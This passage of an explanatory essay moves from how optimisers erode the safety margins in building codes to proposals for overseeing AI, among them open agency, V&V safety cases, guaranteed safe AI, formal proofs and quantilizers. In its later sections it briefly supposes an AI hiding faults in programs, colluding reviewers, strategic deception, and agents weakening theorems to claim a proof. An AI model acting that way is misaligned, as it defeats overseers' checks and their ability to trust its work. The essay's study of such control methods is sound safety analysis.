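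Builders also reject many efficient forms that codes already allow. Ruggiero compares flat concrete slabs with slabs on ribs or beams. The flat slab uses more material, but its formwork is simpler and the whole floor is thinner and cheaper. Drewniok and colleagues cite results for steel buildings showing that a regular grid of columns could save 21 percent of the initial carbon and the best floor decking 22 percent. In the same results, choosing lighter beams afterwards saves at most 7 percent. *System-level design of low-carbon structures*, a dissertation analysing over 200 fully designed structures, likewise finds the greatest opportunities in floors and foundations. Designers can make most of these savings without asking for an exception to the code.

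### Do codes freeze practice?

Brunel's complaint that rules would shackle improvement still has supporters. Orr and colleagues argue that design loads for office floors have hardly changed since New York required 3.6 kilonewtons per square metre in 1862 and London 4.8 in 1909, although surveys of real floors find an average of about 0.5. Their own figures weaken this argument. Codes now typically require 2.0 to 3.0, well below the London figure, and clients often ask for more. The average is also the wrong comparison, because a floor must be safe on the rare days when it is crowded. In one British survey the load stayed below 2.63 in 99.9 percent of cases, which is close to what codes require.

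The same survey of engineers provides a strong argument for fixed values. Respondents' estimates of the average load on an office floor over 60 years ranged from 0.3 to 10 kilonewtons per square metre, and the loads they would design for ranged from 1 to 10. Seven of the 118 who chose a strength for the 200 kilonewton-metre beam picked one below 200. If every firm set its own loads, some buildings would be several times stronger than others, and a checker would have to argue about each assumption. With a published load, a small firm can design an ordinary office safely without doing its own research, and the owner knows in advance what the official will accept.

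For ordinary buildings, that benefit probably outweighs the few percent of material that better factors would save. The complaint is stronger where good tests already exist and only the wait for the next edition of the code is delaying a new form. Even there, as Teichgräber notes, factors fitted more closely to each case can make a standard harder to use, although they bring designs nearer the optimum. The CoDe-S researchers needed only a small step in that direction. They gave different variable loads their own factors, which a designer could still look up in a table.

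## What a strong optimiser does to a code

Buildings designed to codes have a good safety record partly because they are stronger than the codes require. Engineers in the British surveys left between a third and a half of their steel unused, while software that searches for the cheapest design that passes leaves almost none unused.

An optimiser is any process, human or machine, that searches many candidates for the one that scores best. When designs are scored on cost and the code is the only constraint, the search removes the spare strength that designers used to leave. It also tends to select designs whose strength the code's formulas overstate, because those seem to need the least material.

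### Every check at its limit

Suppose strength determines the size of all 100 beams in a building. A steel beam designed exactly to the code's limit has a notional failure probability of about 0.55 percent over 50 years, and one that uses 80 percent of its capacity has about 0.016 percent. If one beam is at the limit and the other 99 are at 80 percent, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 percent. If software brings all 100 to the limit, the chance rises to 42 percent. This assumes the beams fail independently. Shared loads and shared batches of steel would lower the 42 percent, but if one beam yielded, its neighbours would have no strength to spare.

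*Reliability Analysis of Optimally Designed Reinforced Concrete Frames* (Ketkukah, 2016) compares a conventional design for a concrete frame with one that software optimised for cost under the same Eurocode rules. The software cut the cost of beams by 5.1 percent and of columns by 3.2 percent. The reliability index of the critical beam in bending fell from 3.96 to 3.43, which raises its notional failure probability about eightfold, from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 3,300. For columns in compression, the index fell from 5.83 to 5.04. The optimised frame as a whole had an index of 3.33, lower than that of its weakest member, because it could fail in more than one place. Another engineer's conventional design might have had a larger or smaller safety margin for the software to reduce, so the eightfold increase is specific to this frame.

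Some checks should never reach their limits at the same time. *Structural safety when designing lean in the climate emergency* (2021), from the safety panel of Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, points out that the concrete in a ductile beam can never be fully used, because the steel bars have to yield first. An optimiser will try to remove that unused strength unless an engineer has written the order of failure into its constraints.

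### The best-looking of many candidates

The second effect would occur even if designers had never left any spare strength. Suppose software compares *n* designs of equal weight and equal true strength, using a formula whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percent. The software picks the design with the highest predicted strength, which is usually one that the formula overrates. On average, the formula overrates the chosen design by 10 percent multiplied by the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

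| Candidates | Average maximum | Overrating, 10% error | What is left of a factor of 1.5 | Overrating, 6% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.50 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8% | 1.38 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% | 1.30 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% | 1.20 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 39% | 1.08 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 49% | 1.01 | 29% |

On average, a search through a million candidates uses up the whole safety factor of 1.5, leaving no margin for heavy loads or weak steel. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, when writing about business decisions. The row with three candidates is their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces.

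The last column uses the 6 percent error of the steel beam formula, one of the most accurate in the code. With the rest of the earlier reliability calculation unchanged, picking the best-looking of 100 beams lowers β from 2.5 to 1.9 and raises the failure probability from 0.55 percent to about 3 percent. Picking from a million raises it to about 9 percent.

These figures depend on the assumptions, some of which are generous to the argument.

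| Assumption changed | Best of 100 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 49% |
| Candidates share half the variance of the error | 18% | 34% |
| Candidates share nine-tenths of it | 8% | 15% |
| Errors spread evenly, never above 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Errors lognormal, with a longer upper tail | 28% | 62% |
| True strengths also vary by 10% | 18% | 34% |

The least realistic assumption is that the candidates' errors are independent. A million beams that differ by a millimetre in places share nearly all their error, so they count as far fewer independent candidates. A search across many structural forms, each with its own formula, comes closer to the first row. The search cannot select on error that all candidates share, but that error remains. If the formula overstates every candidate by 20 percent, it overstates the winner by 20 percent too.

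The shape of the error distribution matters most in large searches, because the selected design comes from the extreme tail. Engineers rarely have enough tests to measure that tail. Testing a few dozen specimens can show that errors are typically about 10 percent, but not whether one design in a million is wrong by 17 percent or by 60 percent.

If some candidates really are stronger, part of the winner's lead is genuine, and in the last row that part is half. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some of their simulated figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

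The calculation also assumes that the software selects for predicted strength, whereas clients usually ask for the lowest cost. The two criteria are equivalent if the software can shrink each candidate until it just passes, because the design whose strength the formula overrates most can then shrink the most. If costs differ mainly for other reasons, such as simpler formwork, the software selects for those and the overrating is smaller.

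Formulas also differ in accuracy, which affects which design the software chooses. Suppose 50 candidates use a well-tested structural form whose strength formula has a 5 percent error, and 50 use a poorly tested form whose formula has a 15 percent error. If all 100 are equally strong, the strongest-looking candidate in the first group appears 11 percent stronger than it is, and the strongest-looking in the second appears 34 percent stronger. The software will therefore usually choose the poorly tested form.

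Good results on past cases give little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a prediction model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on randomised historical data, yet predicts a large benefit for the option it ranks best when the real benefit is zero. The model is wrong only where data is sparse, and the optimiser chooses an option there. Testing the model on held-back data does not help, because that data has the same gap. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary regression behaves similarly when there are many variables. A strength formula fitted to shallow beams has such a gap for beams 36 inches deep.

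### Failures that coincide

Optimisation can also make buckling more dangerous. Optimised structures can become severely sensitive to small imperfections, a now well-known point for which *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) cites J. M. T. Thompson and Giles Hunt's *A General Theory of Elastic Stability* (1973). If a structure can buckle in two ways at well-separated loads, it may go on carrying load after the first buckle. Optimisation brings the two loads together, because material that only raises the higher one counts as waste, and the two buckles can then combine into a sudden collapse.

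Kouhia and colleagues show a related effect in a single square column, fixed at its base and loaded at its free top. The column can crush or buckle. A "naive" optimiser chooses the width and the grade of material so that both happen exactly at the design load, *P*d. The researchers treat the column as a rigid bar on a spring that yields. In the simpler version of their model, the load at the optimum is

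P/Pd = tanh(a(θ − θ₀)) / (a sin θ)

where θ is the lean of the column, θ₀ its tilt before loading, and *a* four times its length divided by its width. A perfectly straight column reaches the design load. The largest value of the expression gives the strength of a tilted one.

| Length ÷ width | Strength with a tilt of 1 mm per metre | Strength with a tilt of 5 mm per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 67% |
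| 15 | 83% | 61% |
| 20 | 80% | 55% |

A tilt that few people would notice reduces the slenderest column's strength by nearly half. The loss is larger in the more complete model, which includes how compression reduces the column's bending strength. When Kouhia and colleagues minimised sensitivity along with cost, the best design used the weakest permitted material and the stockiest column.

Steel codes already allow for ordinary crookedness in single columns, so a modern check would reject the naive optimum. They are less help with unusual combinations of parts. Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, compressed five ribbed aluminium panels that software had designed using simple buckling theory. Different kinds of buckling interacted in every panel. They highlighted a violent, unpredictable failure in which the whole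 panel and its ribs buckled together, even when the first buckling of the skin had pushed the panel the other way. All five panels were optimised, so the tests do not show how much better a heavier, less refined panel would have done.

Optimising trusses and frames for maximum stiffness also often produces slender members that all reach their buckling loads at once, as Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) note in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*. Requiring a minimum buckling load does not solve this, because it does not control how the structure behaves after buckling. A straight strut can carry slightly more load as it bends after buckling, while a shallow two-bar arch snaps through and loses its strength. Ferrari and Sigmund therefore constrain the slope and curvature of the load path just after buckling. The slope must be close to zero, so that the structure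 does not have a weak direction, and the curvature must be positive, so that the load can still rise. The resulting designs were less sensitive to imperfections, though the method remains computationally difficult and the examples are two-dimensional.

A single allowance for dents may not suit a new shell design. Thin cylinders are the classic case of imperfection sensitivity, and Yang (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, finds that the shape of an imperfection matters as well as its size. A tiny change in that shape can connect the shell to a different local buckle and greatly change the load at which it fails. An optimised wall with an unfamiliar pattern of ribs might therefore be vulnerable to dents that did no harm in the tests behind NASA's knockdown curve.

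### Remedies and their limits

Engineers can give the optimiser a different constraint. In reliability-based design optimisation, which *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) defines formally, the software minimises cost subject to

P(limit state *i* is violated) ≤ pᵢ

for every limit state, where pᵢ is the largest probability the engineer will accept. The software has to add material wherever loads or strengths are especially uncertain, which a fixed factor cannot do. Beck and Gomes compare this with deterministic optimisation, which they say grossly neglects uncertainty, and with a third approach that counts the expected cost of failure. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) also takes account of how badly a design fails, so that a slight overload and a total collapse no longer count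 the same. Its criticism of safety factors is that they usually make designs too heavy but can make an optimised one unreliable.

A reliability constraint deals well with lost spare strength, because an engineer can set a target for the whole frame and stop the software from bringing every member to its limit at once. But the selection problem moves to the model that the software uses to calculate the probability of failure. A search through a million candidates will find designs whose probability of failure the model understates.

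The inputs can also cause a design to miss its reliability target. Aerospace designers often use an "A-basis" strength, a deliberately low estimate that 99 percent of the material should exceed. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) tests this practice on a bar in tension. The bar is heavier than necessary when the target reliability is 99 percent, but if the target is one failure in ten million, its real probability of failure is orders of magnitude too high, and the designer can't tell this from the calculation.

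Robust optimisation favours designs whose performance varies little. *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025) applies it to a truss column with a pointed top, made of ten triangular blocks.

| Design | Mean buckling load | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 99.29 | 0.295 |
| Highest mean | 129.2 | 0.405 |
| Compromise | 125.53 | 0.279 |

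The compromise has a 3 percent lower mean than the strongest design and 31 percent less scatter. In this example, the strongest design is still the better choice, because even three standard deviations below its mean it carries 128.0, more than the compromise carries on average. The compromise would compare better if real imperfections were much larger than the study assumed, or had a different shape from the only one it considered.

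Predictions should be corrected for selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* attributes the problem to taking the winner's estimate at face value, and the Bayesian solution is to move each estimate towards the typical value. If true strengths and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the highest-scoring of a million candidates will look 69 percent stronger than average, but the best estimate is that it is 34 percent stronger. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) subtracts an offset from each candidate's score before choosing, based on how noisy that candidate's estimate is. The Eurocode similarly allows less strength to a formula supported by few tests, but its deduction does not grow with the number of candidates searched.

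Every such correction needs a sound estimate of the errors, and it fails if the software can choose among models. An optimiser that could choose between the standard wind rules and a wind tunnel study would use whichever gave the lower load at each site. Teichgräber and colleagues' extra factor would not cover this, because they derived it for engineers who adopt the better model everywhere.

### AI in the design office

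Researchers now use AI systems as optimisers. *Generative Reliability-Based Design Optimization Using In-Context Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a large language model, which can learn from examples in its instructions, to search for designs. A separate reliability calculation still evaluates each candidate design, so the quality of the result depends on that calculation as much as on the language model.

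Other developers want AI to do more of the engineer's job. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025), from the company P-1 AI, proposes six levels for testing such systems, from recalling facts to reflecting on a whole design. It distinguishes synthesis (producing a design from requirements) from evaluation (working out how a given design performs). Synthesis is usually harder because many designs can meet the same requirements. The paper proposes how to run the tests but gives no error rates for structural work. It cites earlier findings that language models gave unreliable output and did not know industry standards, but such findings become outdated quickly.

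Its distinction between closed and open tasks is more useful for automated code checking. Comparing a beam's moment of 266 kip-feet with its capacity of 379 kip-feet is a closed task that ordinary software can do without AI. Deciding which checks a design needs is an open task. Neema and colleagues give the example of an experienced engineer who sees that a choice of material calls for a vibration analysis. A program that applied every rule of 1940 perfectly would have passed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because those rules did not require a check for wind-induced oscillation.

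The engineer who seals the drawings remains responsible for them, but using AI can change the legal standard a court would apply. *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser 2026, STRUCTURE magazine) describes two hypothetical engineers who submit identical steel connections. One used machine learning for preliminary sizes, checked them by hand or with conservative bounds, recorded every change, and limited the tool to certain steels and prequalified connections. The other copied the sizes from a vendor's website and checked a handful. Naser argues that a court would judge the first engineer by the ordinary standard of professional care, but that the second engineer's design might count as a defective product, which would bring strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

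The vendor in this scenario claims 95 percent reliability. If that means one connection in twenty is wrong, a building with 500 connections has about 25 bad ones, and ten random spot checks have a 60 percent chance of missing them all.

Naser also argues that engineers should disclose their use of machine learning whenever it could change a reasonable owner's or official's decisions. For example, an owner who later converts an office to dense storage might have wanted to know that the tool was weak on unusual loads. Naser calls for better records of the engineer's judgment and sees no need for new regulation.

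The scenarios are hypothetical and assume the same, adequate physical design in both cases, so they leave out the possibility that the search has made the design worse. A hand calculation can expose a faulty machine learning tool, but if the optimiser found an error in the code's formula, the engineer will repeat that error by hand and the records will look exemplary.

### Checking designs selected to pass

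Suppose a checker approves every safe design and rejects 99 percent of unsafe ones. Human designers submit 10,000 proposals, 500 of them unsafe. The checker approves all 9,500 safe designs and about five unsafe ones, so about one approved design in 1,900 is unsafe.

Now suppose an optimiser generates the same 10,000 designs for a single project, runs the checks itself and submits the cheapest that passes. Suppose also that the unsafe designs are cheaper than the safe ones, as is common when the flaw is missing steel. On average about five unsafe designs pass, and if even one does, the optimiser submits an unsafe design. The chance of that is over 99 percent, although the checker is as accurate as before. With only ten unsafe candidates, it would be about 10 percent.

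*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open questions about AI, describes the general problem. An option chosen for its high score on a noisy measure will predictably turn out worse than its score, though careful statistics can reduce the disappointment. A strong search can also reach options for which the measure no longer tracks the goal, and weaker searches may give no warning of this. The paper argues that even human judgment could not be trusted on proposals heavily optimised to look good to the people judging them. The argument is informal, but Northridge fits it, because designers seeking economy had come to use the large joints for which the code's check was least reliable.

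Human designers want approval too, but they usually try a few schemes and mostly copy forms that have worked. Their mistakes don't particularly tend to be the ones a checker would miss. A reviewer's good record with their proposals therefore depends partly on how the designers chose what to submit.

A more thorough review can restore some of the advantage, particularly if critics look for faults and the reviewer has time to follow them up. It helps most if it uses a check that the optimiser has not used. For the winner of a million candidates, which is overrated by 49 percent, a second model with independent errors, applied once, would on average predict the true strength and expose the difference. If the designer then sets the software to maximise the average of the two predictions, the winner will be overrated by 34 percent, and both models will tend to predict that it is strong. A load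 test on the finished part does not share the models' errors, but it is expensive, and for most bridges it comes too late to change the design.

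## Restricting AI plans to forms that can be checked

Instead of improving the checker, an overseer can limit what an AI system may submit, much as the steel code lists the connections a designer may use. The four proposals below don't limit the AI's search, but its result must be in a form that people or a simple program can check.

| Proposal | What the AI submits | What reviewers check | Who checks | What they refuse |
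|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency | A written plan, one of several | Whether the plan makes sense and suits the goal and budget | Other AI systems, then people | Poorly explained plans |
| V&V method | A bounded machine with evidence of its safety | Its behaviour in simulated situations | AI systems and people, who hold a veto | Machines without convincing evidence, and new versions that skip the tests |
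| Specialised transparent programs | A narrow, readable program | The code, proofs about it and test results | People, helped by other programs | Code that nobody can follow |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A system or plan with a safety guarantee | Whether the guarantee follows from a model of the world | A verifier, usually software | Anything without a valid guarantee |

### Written plans and bounded machines

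Eric Drexler proposes an "open agency", in which separate AI systems write plans, review them and carry them out. He objects to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that plans privately and then acts. In his proposal, a person states a goal and a budget, and several AI models write rival plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Further systems, each with a limited task, then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results and suggest revisions. Because the systems that carry out a plan need a written description of it, reviewers can read that description too. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that are poorly explained.

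He has in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already take many people months of coordinated work. He accepts a single agent for driving a car, which requires decisions too fast for this arrangement.

The explanation is the weak point, since it can be persuasive but false. Drexler relies on diverse, independent critics, but he also allows large, highly capable models to fill any or all of the roles. If copies of one model both write and criticise the plan, they may miss the same errors.

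Hollander (2025), who led the creation of three standards for verification and validation, proposes that AI deliver products that others can test. People would ask an AI to design and verify a machine that cures cancer, instead of asking it to cure cancer directly. "Machine" means any bounded system, such as a self-driving car, that cannot improve itself without control. AI systems and people would run the machine through many simulated scenarios, so that reviewers can see it fail before anyone relies on it, and record which situations the tests have covered. They would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for its intended use. People could veto the machine, and every new version would have to go through the same process.

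The method assumes the AI will follow the procedure and accept the veto, and Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025) admits that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. The proposal could fail if the systems that design, test and criticise the machine colluded. It also offers no solution for strategic deception. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* later applied the same thinking to the most advanced AI models themselves, and suggested a "rewind-fix-check loop" in response to incidents at OpenAI.

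### Approved conditions

A self-driving car is usually approved for only some roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. According to Hollander, developers first deploy the car in a few areas and conditions, then widen the domain. To add night driving, for example, they extend the test plan and the safety case, test mostly in simulation, and allow night driving only once they are comfortable with the results. AISC similarly widened its limits on steel connections as new tests came in.

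A steel beam, however, keeps the depth shown on its drawing, while a self-driving car can leave its approved conditions within a minute if fog comes down. The car therefore has to detect the fog and either stop safely or hand over control. Its approval depends on how well it detects that it is leaving those conditions, as well as how well it drives within them.

### Programs and guarantees

A chess player who distrusted an AI could ask it for a program that finds good moves, instead of asking for the moves. The program should be specialised (it only plays chess), transparent (its code is in small parts that people can read), and verifiable by proofs or tests. Reviewers can then play it against other programs thousands of times.

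A hostile AI might still hide a fault in the program. To make this harder, reviewers can have several AI systems write the program separately from the same description and compare the results. They can also look for code that treats one case differently for no good reason, like a calculator with separate circuitry for one particular sum. Nobody knows whether these methods would work against a very capable deceiver.

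*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) asks for a quantitative guarantee, with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on a probability:

P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

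where ε is the greatest risk that people will accept.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a tank 10 metres deep, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. The world model assumes only that the water rises by at most 2 metres an hour and that the pump stops within half an hour of the stop signal, without predicting the actual rate. If the AI plans to send the signal when the water is at 8 metres, the level can reach at most 8 + 2 × 0.5, or 9 metres, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a plan to wait until 9.2 metres, because the water could then reach 10.2. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends deliberate overestimates like these wherever feasible and does not require the world model to be complete.

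### How a proof confines a program

Programmers already use such restrictions. In a memory-safe language, the compiler (which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions) rejects code that might read or write the wrong part of the computer's memory. It also rejects some programs that would have run well. Any checker that never approves a bad program must sometimes reject a good one, because no procedure can correctly answer most questions about what programs do for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this limit applies to the question of whether a program will ever stop.

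A programmer can get a harmless program past a strict checker by supplying a proof. Take a program that adds up a list of *n* numbers, which sit at positions 0 to *n* − 1. It starts with *i* at 0 and, as long as *i* is less than *n*, reads the number at position *i* and adds 1 to *i*. To prove that the program never reads outside the list, the programmer shows that *i* is never negative, because it starts at 0 and only grows, and that *i* is less than *n* at each reading, because the program tests this first. If the programmer had written "less than or equal to *n*" in the test, *i* could equal *n* at a reading, and the proof would fail.

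In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the programmer writes these steps in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because, although a language model may invent nonsense, the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, but says that 300 lines of Python can check one.

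Requiring a formal proof removes much of the danger of a strong search. A million attempts will usually get a bad design past a reviewer who misses 1 percent of faults, but they will not get a proof of a false theorem past the proof checker's kernel unless the kernel has a bug. The search can still exploit mistakes in what people asked the AI to prove.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Until recently, few organisations could afford such proofs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

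In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model, Claude, wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries are part of Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds them random inputs through small programs called entry points to try to make them crash. Random testing can try only some inputs, while a proof covers all inputs up to a stated size.

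EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact conditions.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A kernel of about 8,700 lines of C | 239 entry points, compiled for RISC-V processors |
| What the proof shows | The code does exactly what its specification says | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
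| Inputs | All | Any under 64 megabytes |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About a billion lines |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The proofs also assume that each program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions), with a fixed amount of memory, on a system that behaves like the researchers' model of Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that the entry points never reach, or the versions that run on the ARM and x86 chips in most phones and laptops. An image library that turned every picture upside down could still pass, unless the test included an assertion about the picture's orientation. Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries, and for those the proof covers the patched code.

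The seL4 team therefore proved much more about much less code, so dividing one effort by the other would not be a fair comparison. The drop in human labour is still very large. The Anthropic post names 15 people. If all of them had worked full time for six weeks, the total would be 90 person-weeks, or less than two person-years for all 123 libraries. This leaves out the cost of computing, which was probably considerable. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines, or about 4 million for each entry point. No person could read that many, but only the proof checker's kernel has to process them.

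### Has AI made the restriction cheaper?

A closer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, writing 1.27 million lines of Rocq, six times the length of the seL4 proof. The 102 days are calendar time and do not measure how many hours people worked. Still, few teams could have considered such a project three years earlier.

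Progress was rapid in 2026. In February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reported about 6,000 lines of proof. The researchers guided the model but wrote no proofs directly. By November, agents working in parallel had moved an entire verified C compiler from one proof language to another in six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026).

The same month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified key security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The meaning of the result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, equal to 0.4 percent of the length of the proof. These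 lines contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read them in about six and a half working weeks.

AI has also enlarged the set of programs that people can check, because a program's form matters less when proofs take little work. Programmers used to write code in a simple style so that a proof would be manageable, but Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on Signal's code without changing it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a whole Linux program for the x86 chips in ordinary computers. The method starts from the machine instructions, so it can handle programs from many languages and compilers, and nobody has to trust the compiler.

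So AI has reduced the drawbacks of staying inside the checkable set, at least for software, but has not eliminated them. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove safe. Some of these programs may be safe, but a strict rule would exclude them anyway. People still have to decide what to prove.

### When the specification is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this decision is now the bottleneck. They work for a verification firm, which has an interest in the point, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The system translated the claim into Lean and specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim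 became provable.

Formal statements written by AI often pass a checker without expressing the intended meaning. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5 percent of them expressed the intended meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. An agent rewarded for completing a proof also has an incentive to weaken the theorem when the program contains a bug.

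The best reply is to separate writing the specification from proving that a program meets it. Chaudhuri and colleagues had a human-guided agent write the specifications, and the proving agents could succeed only against the approved version. People can also test a specification on programs they know to be wrong. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, and the reviewer will see that the specification is missing something. This works for sorting because everyone agrees what a sorted list is. People disagree much more about whether anyone can write a specification for open-ended work.

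### When the model is wrong

A proof about the water tank is reliable only if the limit of 2 metres an hour is correct. If a burst main raises the level by 5 metres an hour, the water will reach 10.5 metres and overflow, even if every step of the proof is correct.

Software has the same difficulty when an AI writes the model. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the result was essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 percent for grammar and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

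Engineers can avoid most of this by proving properties of the machine instructions, as in the Anthropic, Google and x86 projects. They still need a model of the processor, but the same model works for many programs, and engineers can test it against a reference. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest checking models that can run by feeding the same inputs to the model and the real program and comparing the outputs.

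No shared, well-tested model exists for the human body or an economy. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world model would have to be about as capable as the AI it confines. For example, if the model could not distinguish safe code from code with a hidden weakness, a cautious verifier would have to reject all code. Defenders reply that the model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. An engineer can show that a bridge will survive a given earthquake without modelling the climate.

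Each side is right about different specifications. Checking that an AI never sends data outside a given channel requires a model of some hardware and software, which engineers know how to build. But no existing model of the body is nearly good enough to check that a drug harms nobody. Making the model deliberately cautious does not help much, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out every drug.

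### Plans that do not fit

Foretellix concedes that some requests do not correspond to machines. For instance, a government that wants advice during a crisis cannot wait for a verified crisis-advising machine, and the advice may depend on facts that nobody foresaw. In other cases, people cannot separate the machine from the AI that built it, and Foretellix suggests that they might decide not to go ahead.

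Tests in which an AI must produce both a program and its proof from a human-written specification give a rough measure of this loss. *Provably Safe AI* reports success rates of 27 to 82 percent, depending on the language. Some of the failures were probably correct programs without a proof, which a strict rule would have rejected. Results from 2026 suggest that the rates are now higher, but someone had already written the specifications for these tasks.

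The main reply is that a designer can often change the task. A laboratory that cannot prove a drug harmless can still ask for a machine that makes the drug to a stated purity, and test the drug itself on patients in the usual way. This takes longer, and a competitor who skips the checks may finish first. Foretellix expects urgency and competition to sometimes lead people to verify only part of a system and knowingly take a risk on the rest. For work that fits no checkable form, some researchers would instead limit how far an AI may depart from how trusted people already act.

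## Keeping AI plans close to trusted behaviour

A government cannot write a specification for the advice it needs in a crisis, but its officials have handled earlier crises. Developers could train an AI system to act much as the best officials would, with limited room to improve on them. The officials' way of acting is then the trusted policy, where a policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Reviewers can trust a plan because it resembles plans that worked before, just as early builders trusted their girders, so they do not have to follow the reasoning behind every plan.

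An AI that copied the trusted policy perfectly would add no risk, but it would do no better than the people it copied. Researchers have looked for ways to let it do better while limiting the added risk.

### Picking from the best trusted actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one method, the "quantilizer". It ranks the actions trusted people might take by score, then picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, it imitates those people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring action they might ever take.

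Suppose hospital administrators write plans to shorten a waiting list, and an AI scores each plan by how short the list becomes. One plan in 10,000 shortens the list by removing patients who still need treatment, and it gets the highest score. An optimiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 picks at random from the highest-scoring 100 of every 10,000 plans, so it chooses the harmful one 1 time in 100, which is 100 times as often as the administrators would.

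The same limit applies to any kind of harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding the lowest-scoring 99 percent makes the remaining actions 100 times as likely as before, so in general

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted source / q

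Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also reports that Taylor proved quantilizers are optimal among methods that stay within this limit on harm.

The table shows what the added risk buys in the hospital example if the plans' scores follow a normal distribution.

| q | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score, in standard deviations above the administrators' average |
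|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 3.37 |
| 0.0001 | Certain | 3.96 |

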